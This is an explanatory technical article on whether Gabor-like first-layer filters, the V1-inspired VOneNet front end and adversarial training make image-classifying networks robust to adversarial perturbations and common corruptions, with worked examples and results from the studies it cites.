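# Gabor-like first layers, VOneNet and adversarial robustness

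## Gabor filters, small perturbations and shortcut features

A Gabor filter is a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope. It looks like a small patch of stripes and responds to edges of one orientation and scale. Neuroscientists use Gabor filters to model cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision in primates. The first layer of an artificial network that classifies images slides small grids of weights, also called filters, across the pixels, and after training many of them look very similar to Gabor filters.

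A change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had just got right. Some networks resist these changes better than others, and their first-layer filters often differ too. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) put a fixed, Gabor-based model of V1 in front of ordinary networks, which made them harder to fool. They call the result a VOneNet. Adversarial training, another defence, tends to produce smoother first-layer filters although it places no demand on filter shape. These observations alone do not establish that the right filters make a network robust, or that they keep it from relying on superficial cues. Checking these two claims takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

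### The Gabor function and the cells it models

Up to a change of symbols, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) gives the Gabor function as

$$g(x,y)=e^{-(u^2+\gamma^2v^2)/(2\sigma^2)}\,\cos(\psi+2\pi f u)$$

with $u=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $v=y\cos\theta-x\sin\theta$. The exponential is the bell-shaped envelope and the cosine supplies the stripes. Position $(x,y)$ runs from the centre of the filter, and $(u,v)$ is the same position on axes turned through the angle $\theta$. Since the cosine varies only along $u$, the stripes run along $v$, and $\theta$ sets their orientation.

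The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so a higher $f$ gives finer stripes. The envelope's width $\sigma$ and the frequency $f$ together determine how many stripes are visible before the pattern fades out. An aspect ratio $\gamma$ below 1 stretches the envelope along the stripes. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes within the envelope. At $\psi=0$ a bright stripe with dark flanks sits in the middle, so the filter responds strongly to a thin bright line. At $\psi=\pi/2$ the middle falls on the boundary between a bright and a dark stripe, so the filter responds strongly to an edge.

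A Gabor filter can be smooth or jagged, depending on its frequency $f$. With $f=0$ and $\psi=0$, it is a blob that averages nearby pixels. With $f$ at half a cycle per pixel, its weights change sign from each pixel to the next, which is as jagged as a filter on a pixel grid can be. An argument for Gabor-like filters is therefore not an argument for smooth ones, or vice versa.

The link to biology goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who divided V1 neurons into simple and complex cells. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models*, lists their criteria for a simple cell: it has distinct regions where light excites or inhibits it, it sums its inputs roughly linearly, and excitation and inhibition balance under diffuse light. A cell that sums its inputs linearly acts as a filter, which is most commonly modeled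 as a Gabor function, though Lindeberg prefers derivatives of a Gaussian on theoretical grounds.

Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond about equally wherever the stripes fall within their patch of the visual field, which no single linear filter can do. In the usual account, which *From receptive profiles to a metric model of V1* (2018) calls the "energy model", a complex cell sums the squared responses of two simple cells that have the same orientation and scale but differ in phase by 90 degrees. If a grating of the preferred frequency has phase $\varphi$, one simple cell responds in proportion to $\cos\varphi$ and the other in proportion to $\sin\varphi$. Since $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$, the sum stays the same as the grating slides.

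Artificial networks usually learn oriented filters without being designed to. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has 64 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels, trained only to get image labels right. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows pictures of these filters, and many are edge detectors, often in colour. Fixing the pattern in advance seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which AlexNet kept its standard accuracy after researchers replaced its first filters with Gabor filters. An ordinary, easily fooled network therefore already has something like a Gabor front end, so the presence of striped filters alone cannot explain why some networks are robust and others are fragile.

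### Adversarial perturbations and common corruptions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. Researchers measure its size with one of three norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, a change of $(-e,+e,-e)$ to three pixels has an $L_\infty$ norm of $e$, an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{3}\,e$ and an $L_1$ norm of $3e$. An $L_\infty$ limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an $L_1$ limit allows large changes to a few pixels.

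The perturbation budget is the largest norm that an attack may use, and a robustness figure means little without it. Dapello and colleagues ran their weaker attacks with budgets of 1/1020 in $L_\infty$, 0.15 in $L_2$ and 40 in $L_1$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, and their stronger attacks with budgets four times as large. The weaker $L_\infty$ budget is a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image.

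To find a damaging perturbation within the budget, a white-box attack uses the network's own gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the loss $L$ (a number for how wrong the network's output is). The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for an $L_\infty$ budget in essentially this form:

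$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

$\theta$ now stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Each round moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget. Chen and colleagues attacked standard, undefended versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which correctly classify 57% to 76% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a set with 1,000 classes. Seven PGD steps with an $L_2$ budget of 3 reduced the accuracy of all three to below 0.4%.

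PGD can miss a perturbation that would fool the network, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on true robustness. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this limit is fairly tight. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from the networks they tested and applies less reliably to a network that adds random noise, where a single gradient can mislead the attacker.

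Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the network's weights solve

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

so that each image has its own worst perturbation $\delta_i$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately at each training step; the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that result.

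Unlike adversarial perturbations, common corruptions such as noise, blur, weather effects and compression are not chosen by an opponent. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities each to ImageNet's validation images. They discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to show how a network copes with damage it has not met. They divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's so that severe corruptions such as fog do not outweigh milder ones such as brightness changes. A network can do well on either ImageNet-C or an adversarial test and badly on the other, because ImageNet-C measures average accuracy over damage that is the same for every network, while an adversarial test measures the worst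 case over damage tailored to one network.

### Shortcut features and non-robust features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps a network on test data from the same distribution as its training data but fails when the distribution changes. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the positions change. In a real example, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

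The idea of a non-robust feature comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, for them, is any function $h$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and unit variance, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

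$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,h(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust: it predicts the label well, and a tiny perturbation can flip it.

To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy was 63.3% when the new labels were chosen at random and 43.7% when every image in a class got the same new label, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

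The result drew objections at once. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to faint robust cues that the perturbations had carried into the randomly relabelled images. This does not explain the 43.7%, because the robust cues in that set point to the wrong class and should lower accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as a separate class, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good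 representations from them alone. The safest reading is that non-robust features explain some adversarial examples but probably not all.

Shortcuts and non-robust features are easy to confuse because both predict the label but can later cause errors, though they fail under different conditions. Grass behind a cow is a shortcut that fails when the cow is on a beach, but no change of 4/255 per pixel makes a meadow look like a beach. The fine texture of an animal's fur might be the reverse case, a real property of the animal that holds in any setting but that a faint perturbation can overwrite. There is no obvious reason why a defence against small perturbations would reduce a network's reliance on background cues such as grass.

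The categories overlap. Geirhos and colleagues count nearly invisible high-frequency patterns among shortcut opportunities, and they attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning. On that view, an attack is another change of conditions. This wider definition of shortcuts is defensible, but it makes the claim that robust networks use fewer shortcuts true almost by definition. Here, "shortcut features" therefore means cues that fail under ordinary changes of setting.

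### Two filters worked by hand

Two filters, each three pixels wide, illustrate how much filter shape could help against a small perturbation. The filter $[-1,2,-1]$ responds to fine detail, and $[1,2,1]$ smooths. Both are one-dimensional Gabor filters with phase zero and the same envelope (weights in the ratio 1:2:1), but the first has a frequency of half a cycle per pixel and the second has a frequency of zero. The absolute values of each filter's weights sum to 4. In this example, the perturbation changes each of the three pixels by at most $e$.

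| Perturbation | Change in response of $[-1,2,-1]$ | Change in response of $[1,2,1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, $(-e,+e,-e)$ | $4e$ | $0$ |
| Constant, $(+e,+e,+e)$ | $0$ | $4e$ |

The worst case is $4e$ for both. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the general rule that, under an $L_\infty$ budget, the worst perturbation follows the sign of each weight and changes the response by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Smoothness affects which perturbation is worst, but not how much that perturbation changes the response.

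The smooth filter has no advantage under the $L_2$ or $L_1$ norm either. A perturbation with an $L_2$ budget of $e$ can change a single response by at most $\sqrt{6}\,e$ for both filters, and one with an $L_1$ budget of $e$ can change it by at most $2e$ for both. Over a whole image, the most that a filter can magnify a perturbation in $L_2$ is the largest magnitude of its Fourier transform, which Pérez and colleagues use to bound their Gabor layers. The two filters' transforms are $2-2\cos\omega$ and $2+2\cos\omega$, and each peaks at 4, the first at the finest detail and the second at uniform brightness.

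Any advantage has to come from the images. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that for a linear feature with weights $a$, under a budget $\epsilon$,

$$\text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The numerator $\|a\|_*$ is the worst-case gain just worked out, which is equal for the two filters. The denominator $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the typical size of the filter's response to real images, which differs between them. Natural images vary mostly at low spatial frequencies, so neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If, for illustration, adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.9 and pixels two apart 0.81, the standard deviation of the response is about 3.85 for $[1,2,1]$ and 0.65 for $[-1,2,-1]$, in units of the pixels' own standard deviation. The same $4e$ is therefore roughly six times larger relative to the signal in the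 fine-detail filter. Later layers that use this weak signal must amplify it, which also amplifies the perturbation. With uncorrelated pixels, both standard deviations would be 2.45 and the perturbation would be equally large relative to the signal in both filters.

A strong response must also help predict the label to be useful. Goh checked this for one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, trucks and frogs, under an $L_2$ attacker, and found high-frequency features both less useful and less robust. That favours smooth filters, but he could also combine many weak, fragile features into a single useful one. A network that smooths its input loses that information, and probably some accuracy on clean images.

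V1-like filters are not the smoothest possible filters. A simple cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions balance, so, like the filter $[-1,2,-1]$, it does not respond to a uniform shift in brightness. If its stripes are several pixels wide, it also averages out most pixel-by-pixel alternation. An attacker can change its response by adding a faint grating with the same stripes.

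## How VOneNet works and where its robustness comes from

Dapello and colleagues developed VOneNet after finding that networks that better predict V1 activity also stay more accurate under attack. They measured how well the internal responses of 30 networks trained on ImageNet predicted the activity of 102 neurons in macaque V1, recorded for 450 texture and noise images, and then attacked each network with their three weaker budgets. The correlation between V1 prediction and accuracy under attack was r = 0.85. Three of the networks had been adversarially trained, and these explained more of the V1 activity than any of the others. Without them the correlation was 0.73, so the match to V1 still accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy among the other 27.

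This does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, because some other property, such as smoother filters, could produce both the resemblance and the robustness. Dapello and colleagues tested the idea more directly by building a V1-like front end by hand and training the layers after it as usual.

### From photograph to noisy response

An ImageNet photograph enters the VOneBlock as 224 by 224 pixels, which the model treats as 8 degrees of the visual field, or 28 pixels per degree. The block first applies 512 Gabor filters, each to a single colour channel, on a grid of 56 by 56 positions. The researchers drew the filters' orientations, frequencies, sizes and shapes at random from distributions measured in primate V1, and the filters stay fixed during training. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques,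 2025) gives the original frequency range as 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, so the filters' finest stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the broadest every 56.

Half of the 512 channels are simple cells, which keep positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other 256 are complex cells, which follow the energy model.

Then comes the V1 noise. The block rescales its responses so that the average is 0.324, the mean number of spikes that a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds when it sees an image. It turns each response $z$ into

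$$r=z+\sqrt{z}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

with a fresh, independent $\varepsilon$ for every unit, so the variance of the noise equals the response. For an average response the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.324}\approx0.57$, which is larger than the response itself. The noise stays on after training, so the same photograph produces different values each time.

A trained 1×1 convolution then mixes the 512 noisy values at each position into the smaller number of channels that the next block takes as input. The rest of the network is unchanged. The version built from ResNet50 is called VOneResNet50. The researchers also built versions from AlexNet and CORnet-S, and the VOneBlock made all three base networks more robust.

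### Good averages, but first in neither test

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with a plain ResNet50 and with two training-based defences, adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and ANT+SIN. ANT+SIN trains on images with adversarial noise and on photographs repainted in other styles. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | Clean images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Mean of attacks and corruptions | Mean of all three |
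|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 27.6 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| ANT+SIN | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 54.3 |

VOneResNet50 has the best averages, but adversarial training does better on attacks and ANT+SIN does much better on corruptions. VOneResNet50 leads overall because each of those methods does little or nothing against the kind of damage it was not designed for. On corruptions, VOneResNet50 improves on plain ResNet50 by only 1.2 points. Against attacks, it nearly matches adversarial training while losing 3.9 points of clean accuracy rather than 13.2, and it avoids the extra computation of generating attacks during training.

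That near-tie depends on the attack budgets. The white-box column averages six attacks, and the largest $L_\infty$ budget is 1/255, a quarter of the budget used in adversarial training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the near-tie holds at larger budgets.

### Attacking a network that adds noise

Because a single noisy gradient can mislead an attacker, Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten noise draws at every PGD step. They wrote the noise in the form given above, so the response is an ordinary differentiable function of the image once $\varepsilon$ is drawn. More steps made the attack stronger, and larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero. Both results suggest that the gradients carried useful information.

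Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test with a much larger perturbation limit. They put the VOneBlock in front of a small convolutional network, trained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255, the usual limit for that dataset. PGD with averaged gradients reduced its accuracy to 9.47%, compared with 31.49% for an adversarially trained network with almost the same clean accuracy. The VOneBlock network therefore did slightly worse than guessing, which would score 10%, but better than an undefended network, which falls to about zero at this limit.

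In their tests, AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is normally stronger than plain PGD, overestimated the VOneBlock network's robustness. Under AutoAttack's setting for randomised models, the network's accuracy was 27.57%, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 26.18%, so AutoAttack alone would have made the two defences look about equal. The VOneBlock network's lower accuracy under PGD is the more reliable figure because it sets a tighter upper limit on robustness.

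The best evidence for ImageNet comes from Piper and colleagues, who retrained a slightly modified VOneResNet50 and attacked it with 64 PGD steps. Its accuracy was 62.6% at a perturbation size of 1/1020 and 30.4% at 1/255, compared with 23.4% and 0.4% for plain ResNet50. It fell to 1.2% at 4/255 and to zero at 16/255. Averaging 64 gradients instead of ten lowered accuracy at 1/255 only marginally, so the protection against small perturbations looks real.

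*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse Swin-L as the best ImageNet entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The network gets 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images. It has a different architecture from ResNet50 as well as a different defence, so its lead of about 60 points over VOneNet doesn't measure the effect of the front end alone. But the difference in architecture can't plausibly explain enough of the gap to make VOneNet competitive at that budget.

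### What each part contributes

Dapello and colleagues retrained VOneResNet50 six times, each time with one part of the VOneBlock removed or altered. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No V1 noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No high-frequency filters (above 2 cycles per degree) | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
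| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No low-frequency filters (below 2 cycles per degree) | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gabor parameters sampled uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, VOneNet's white-box accuracy falls to about 20.5%, only 4 points above plain ResNet50, so fixed Gabor filters with realistic nonlinearities do little against attacks on their own. Su and Kempe found the same at a perturbation size of 8/255, where the accuracy of their noise-free version was 0.93%.

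VOneNet's robustness depends on its V1 filters as well as its noise. When Dapello and colleagues added identical noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, the mean score across attacks and corruptions rose by less than half of VOneNet's total gain. On the same measure, adding noise to the V1 filters raised the score by 14.6 points, from about 31.0 to 45.6. The researchers report that the filters more than double the noise's contribution, which implies that the same noise adds less than 7.3 points in a plain ResNet50.

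The control does not fully settle which property of the front end makes the noise effective. Plain ResNet50's first layer differs from the VOneBlock in filter shape, but it also has trainable filters, far fewer channels and no complex cells. Su and Kempe added the V1 noise to fixed filters with random weights, and accuracy under PGD was 0.07%, so fixing the filters is not enough. They also replaced the whole VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelets (localised waves, much like Gabor filters), and added noise of constant size. One version kept 24.84% accuracy under the same attack, well above the VOneBlock's 9.47%, though its clean accuracy was 12.5 points lower. Some structure in the filters clearly matters, but it does not have to come from measurements of monkeys.

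The noise ablation also weakens the correlation between V1 similarity and robustness that motivated the project. VOneNets with and without noise explain V1 activity about equally well, but those with noise are far more robust. A good match to V1's average responses is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

Removing the high-frequency filters lowered white-box accuracy by 3.8 points. It should have raised it if VOneNet were robust only because it discards fine detail. This is weak evidence against smoothing alone as the explanation, because clean accuracy fell too, and the ratio of white-box to clean accuracy stayed at 71% after rounding. The full filter bank also has nothing tuned to stripes finer than 5 pixels, so every variant already neglects the very finest detail.

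### How noise can protect a network

Most of the benefit of the noise comes from training with it, rather than from disrupting the attacker's gradients during the attack. When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and switched it off during the attack, more than half of the gain in white-box accuracy remained. Later layers that have to classify images through heavy noise learn to rely on patterns that survive it. Where the noise is added also seems to matter, since ANT+SIN trains with noise added to the pixels and gains almost nothing against white-box attacks.

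*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the effect in terms of the spread of responses. In a VOneNet, one clean image produces a cloud of responses, and a weak perturbation does not push the responses outside that cloud. Adversarial training instead keeps the responses to nearby images close together.

A rough calculation suggests why this protection fails so abruptly. Suppose a perturbation shifts every unit's response by 0.05 while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57. The noise hides this shift in any single unit. Averaging over $n$ units reduces the independent noise to $0.57/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves a coordinated shift at 0.05, so the two are equal at about 130 units. If the shift is four times as large, they are equal at about eight units. Later layers pool over hundreds of channels and many positions, which helps an attacker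 who can coordinate the shifts as much as it helps the network. Real perturbations do not shift all units equally, but the fall from 30.4% at 1/255 to 1.2% at 4/255 is consistent with this explanation.

VOneNets and adversarially trained networks also differ in how their responses change over a video. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured how sharply the path of a network's responses bends from frame to frame. Adversarial training straightens the path. In a VOneNet, the path becomes straighter through the V1 filters, then bends sharply at the noise layer. With the noise off, the path bends less in later layers, but still more than at the V1 filters. So a network can resist small attacks without having the straighter response path that adversarial training produces.

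### Does it matter that the filters follow primate data?

Uniform sampling draws the Gabor parameters evenly from the biological range instead of matching how often they occur in V1. This makes no detectable difference to white-box accuracy in the table above. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) seem to contradict this result in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, where they report that uniform sampling makes a VOneNet 8.72% worse.

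But their networks had no noise, used Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) and were tested only on common corruptions, not adversarial attacks. The 8.72% is also a relative figure. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was about 23.9% with biological sampling, 21.8% with uniform sampling and 22.1% for plain ResNet18, so switching from biological to uniform sampling lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Dapello and colleagues also found a loss on corruptions, but a smaller one of 1.1 points.

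The larger loss may be related to the range of frequencies, which in the Tiny ImageNet version extends to 11.3 cycles per degree, or stripes less than 3 pixels wide. Barbulescu and colleagues found that in the uniform version, small filters with very fine stripes, which are rare in V1, influenced later layers the most. Biological sampling shifted that influence to larger filters with somewhat coarser stripes. This supports primate statistics as a sensible choice for handling corrupted images. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so the word "necessary" in its title cannot apply to adversarial robustness.

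No single mix of V1 cells is best for every corruption either. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, trained eight versions of VOneNet on Tiny ImageNet. The version with only low-frequency filters was 33.4% accurate on defocused images, compared with 16.9% for the standard version, but it was 13 points less accurate on clean images. None of the eight beat plain ResNet18 in all four categories of corruption, but averaging their outputs did, with a relative gain of 38% and no loss of clean accuracy.

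Much of that gain comes from averaging alone. Mean accuracy on corruptions was about 23% for one ResNet18, 28% for eight copies of the standard VOneNet and 31% for the eight different versions, so variety in the front end accounts for the last 3 points. Baidya and colleagues also tried to train a single network to imitate the ensemble. This worked only when that network had a VOneBlock without noise, although noise is the component that matters most against attacks.

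### Adding the retina and thalamus

In primates, the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, process an image before it reaches V1. Piper and colleagues built a model of these stages, the SubcorticalBlock, and placed it before a VOneBlock. They call the combination an EVNet. The SubcorticalBlock first subtracts the image's average brightness and divides by it. It then applies round filters that subtract a blurred surround from a small centre, divides each response by the local contrast and adds noise of its own. Separate pathways model P cells, which carry colour, and M cells, which do not.

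The EVNet with a ResNet50 back end had 38.8% accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 and 3.0% at 4/255, compared with 30.4% and 1.2% for VOneResNet50. Its mean accuracy on corruptions was 1.5 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.5 points lower. The extra stage improves robustness, but it does not greatly increase the size of attack the network can withstand.

Removing the VOneBlock from the EVNet lowered overall robustness, a mean over attacks, corruptions and changes of style, from 44.6% to 44.3%. Accuracy under attack fell by 2 points, to 51.8%, while accuracy on corruptions and clean images rose slightly. VOneResNet50 scored 50.5% on the same attacks, none stronger than 1/255. A front end of round filters, with no Gabor filters, was therefore at least as robust to these attacks as VOneNet. However, the model still had the SubcorticalBlock's noise, and its later layers could still learn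 oriented filters. When Piper and colleagues instead removed that noise and strengthened the V1 noise to compensate, accuracy under attack fell by 5.3 points.

The front ends also change shape bias, which was 18.8% for ResNet50, 31.6% for VOneResNet50 and 48.9% for the EVNet. Removing the P cells from the EVNet raised its shape bias to 77.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 70.5% to 60.7% and made it less robust overall, so a higher shape bias does not always mean a better network.

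Piper and colleagues also combined the front ends with PRIME, a training method that applies random transformations to the images. Overall robustness, now including the larger attack budgets, was 36.5% for ResNet50 with PRIME, 42.1% for VOneResNet50 with PRIME and 42.7% for the EVNet with PRIME. The front ends helped almost entirely against attacks, where accuracy rose from 14.3% to 28.7% for VOneResNet50 and 30.7% for the EVNet. On corruptions, which PRIME already handles well, neither front end added as much as a percentage point.

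## What adversarial training does to first-layer filters, and whether filter shape is enough

VOneNet's designers chose its first-layer filters in advance. With adversarial training, the network learns these filters instead, so we can see what kind of first layer develops when a network is trained to resist attacks. If robust networks always learned similar filters, that would be some reason to think the filters matter for robustness.

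### Smoother filters with less colour

Chen and colleagues adversarially trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an $L_2$ budget of 3. Attacks with this budget reduced the standard versions to below 0.4% accuracy, while the robust versions kept 22% to 36%. On clean images, the robust versions were 17 to 26 points less accurate than the standard ones.

The researchers paired each of the 64 first-layer filters in standard AlexNet with the robust AlexNet filter whose weights had the highest rank correlation with its own. Some pairs matched closely, with correlations as high as 0.93, so adversarial training had kept some of the same patterns. The robust filter in each pair was usually smoother. Edge detectors that were colourful in the standard network were often black and white in the robust one, and the robust filters were less varied overall. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 changed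 in similar ways.

The table gives the mean total variation of the filters over all convolutional layers and the accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise. The accuracy figures cover only photographs that both versions of a network classify correctly without noise.

| Network | Total variation, standard | Total variation, robust | Accuracy with noise, standard (%) | Accuracy with noise, robust (%) |
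|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 | 10.8 | 56.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 | 56.4 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 45.7 | 33.6 |

ResNet-50 is an exception to the paper's general claim that robust networks have smoother filters. Its first layer did become smoother, so the increase in total variation must come from later layers. Total variation also depends on the size of the weights, since halving every weight halves it without changing the pattern. The side-by-side pictures of the filters are therefore better evidence of a change in shape than the averages.

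Chen and colleagues suspected that smooth filters block pixel-by-pixel noise. They gave both AlexNets the same photographs with and without mild Gaussian noise and measured the total variation of each first-layer output map. The noise made most of the maps rougher in the standard network but made almost no difference in the robust one. The robust AlexNet had never trained on Gaussian noise, so this is good evidence that its first layer filters noise out.

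Filtering out noise in the first layer does not ensure that the whole network classifies noisy images accurately, though. The robust AlexNet was about five times as accurate on these images as the standard one. The robust GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also had smoother first layers than their standard versions, but they were less accurate on noisy images.

### Are robust networks more like V1?

Chen and colleagues measured only the smoothness of the filters, and smoother filters are not necessarily more Gabor-like. The direct test would be to fit a Gabor function to each first-layer filter before and after adversarial training and compare the fitting errors.

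Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, measured which spatial frequencies a network's units prefer. They showed each network 1,000 Gabor patches (ten orientations, ten phases and ten frequencies) and recorded the responses in whichever layer best predicted the activity of 166 macaque V1 neurons. That layer may be several layers deep, so their results describe the tuning of its units, not the shape of first-layer weights.

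The score is one minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of preferred spatial frequency in the network and in macaque V1, so a perfect match scores 1. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 ± 0.033 to 0.817 ± 0.032 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 ± 0.039 to 0.790 ± 0.036 for ResNet-18. The errors are standard deviations over 1,000 random samples of 150 units. The increase for ResNet-50 is modest, and the increase for ResNet-18 is well within the error. A correlation of 0.54 between the score and accuracy under attack, across 40 networks, is better evidence of a link. Even the robust networks had many units that preferred the finest stripes in the test, at 8.75 cycles per degree, while only 4 of the 101 V1 cells in the comparison preferred frequencies that high.

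Kong and colleagues also split the variation in a layer's responses to natural images into principal components, ordered from largest to smallest, and fitted a power law in which the variance of the $n$th component is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. According to a theory they were testing, an $\alpha$ below 1 means that the responses carry so much fine detail that a tiny change to the image can alter them drastically. In macaque V1, $\alpha$ was at least 1. Adversarial training raised $\alpha$ in both ResNets but left it well below 1. Across the 40 networks, $\alpha$ correlated weakly with robustness (0.36), and the correlation was no longer significant when they chose the layer by a different method.

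The match to V1 activity was more consistent. Both robust ResNets predicted V1 responses better than their standard versions, and across the 40 networks, V1 prediction correlated with accuracy under attack at 0.77, close to the 0.85 that Dapello and colleagues found with different neurons. But V1 prediction stopped improving once the $L_2$ training budget reached 0.5. Training with larger budgets makes a network robust to larger attacks, so beyond that point robustness grows but the network doesn't resemble V1 any more closely.

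### Single-pixel filters on small images

Robust networks do not always learn smooth filters. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and found that it used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it did nothing but rescale the image. Together with the bias and the ReLU that follow (a ReLU sets negative values to zero), the output for a pixel of value $x$ is

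$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now constants that the network learns. If $\alpha=1$, any pixel with a value below $\beta-\epsilon$ produces zero, whatever an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ does to it. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so a threshold can remove the perturbation and keep the digit. A single-pixel filter passes all spatial frequencies equally, which makes it neither smooth nor striped.

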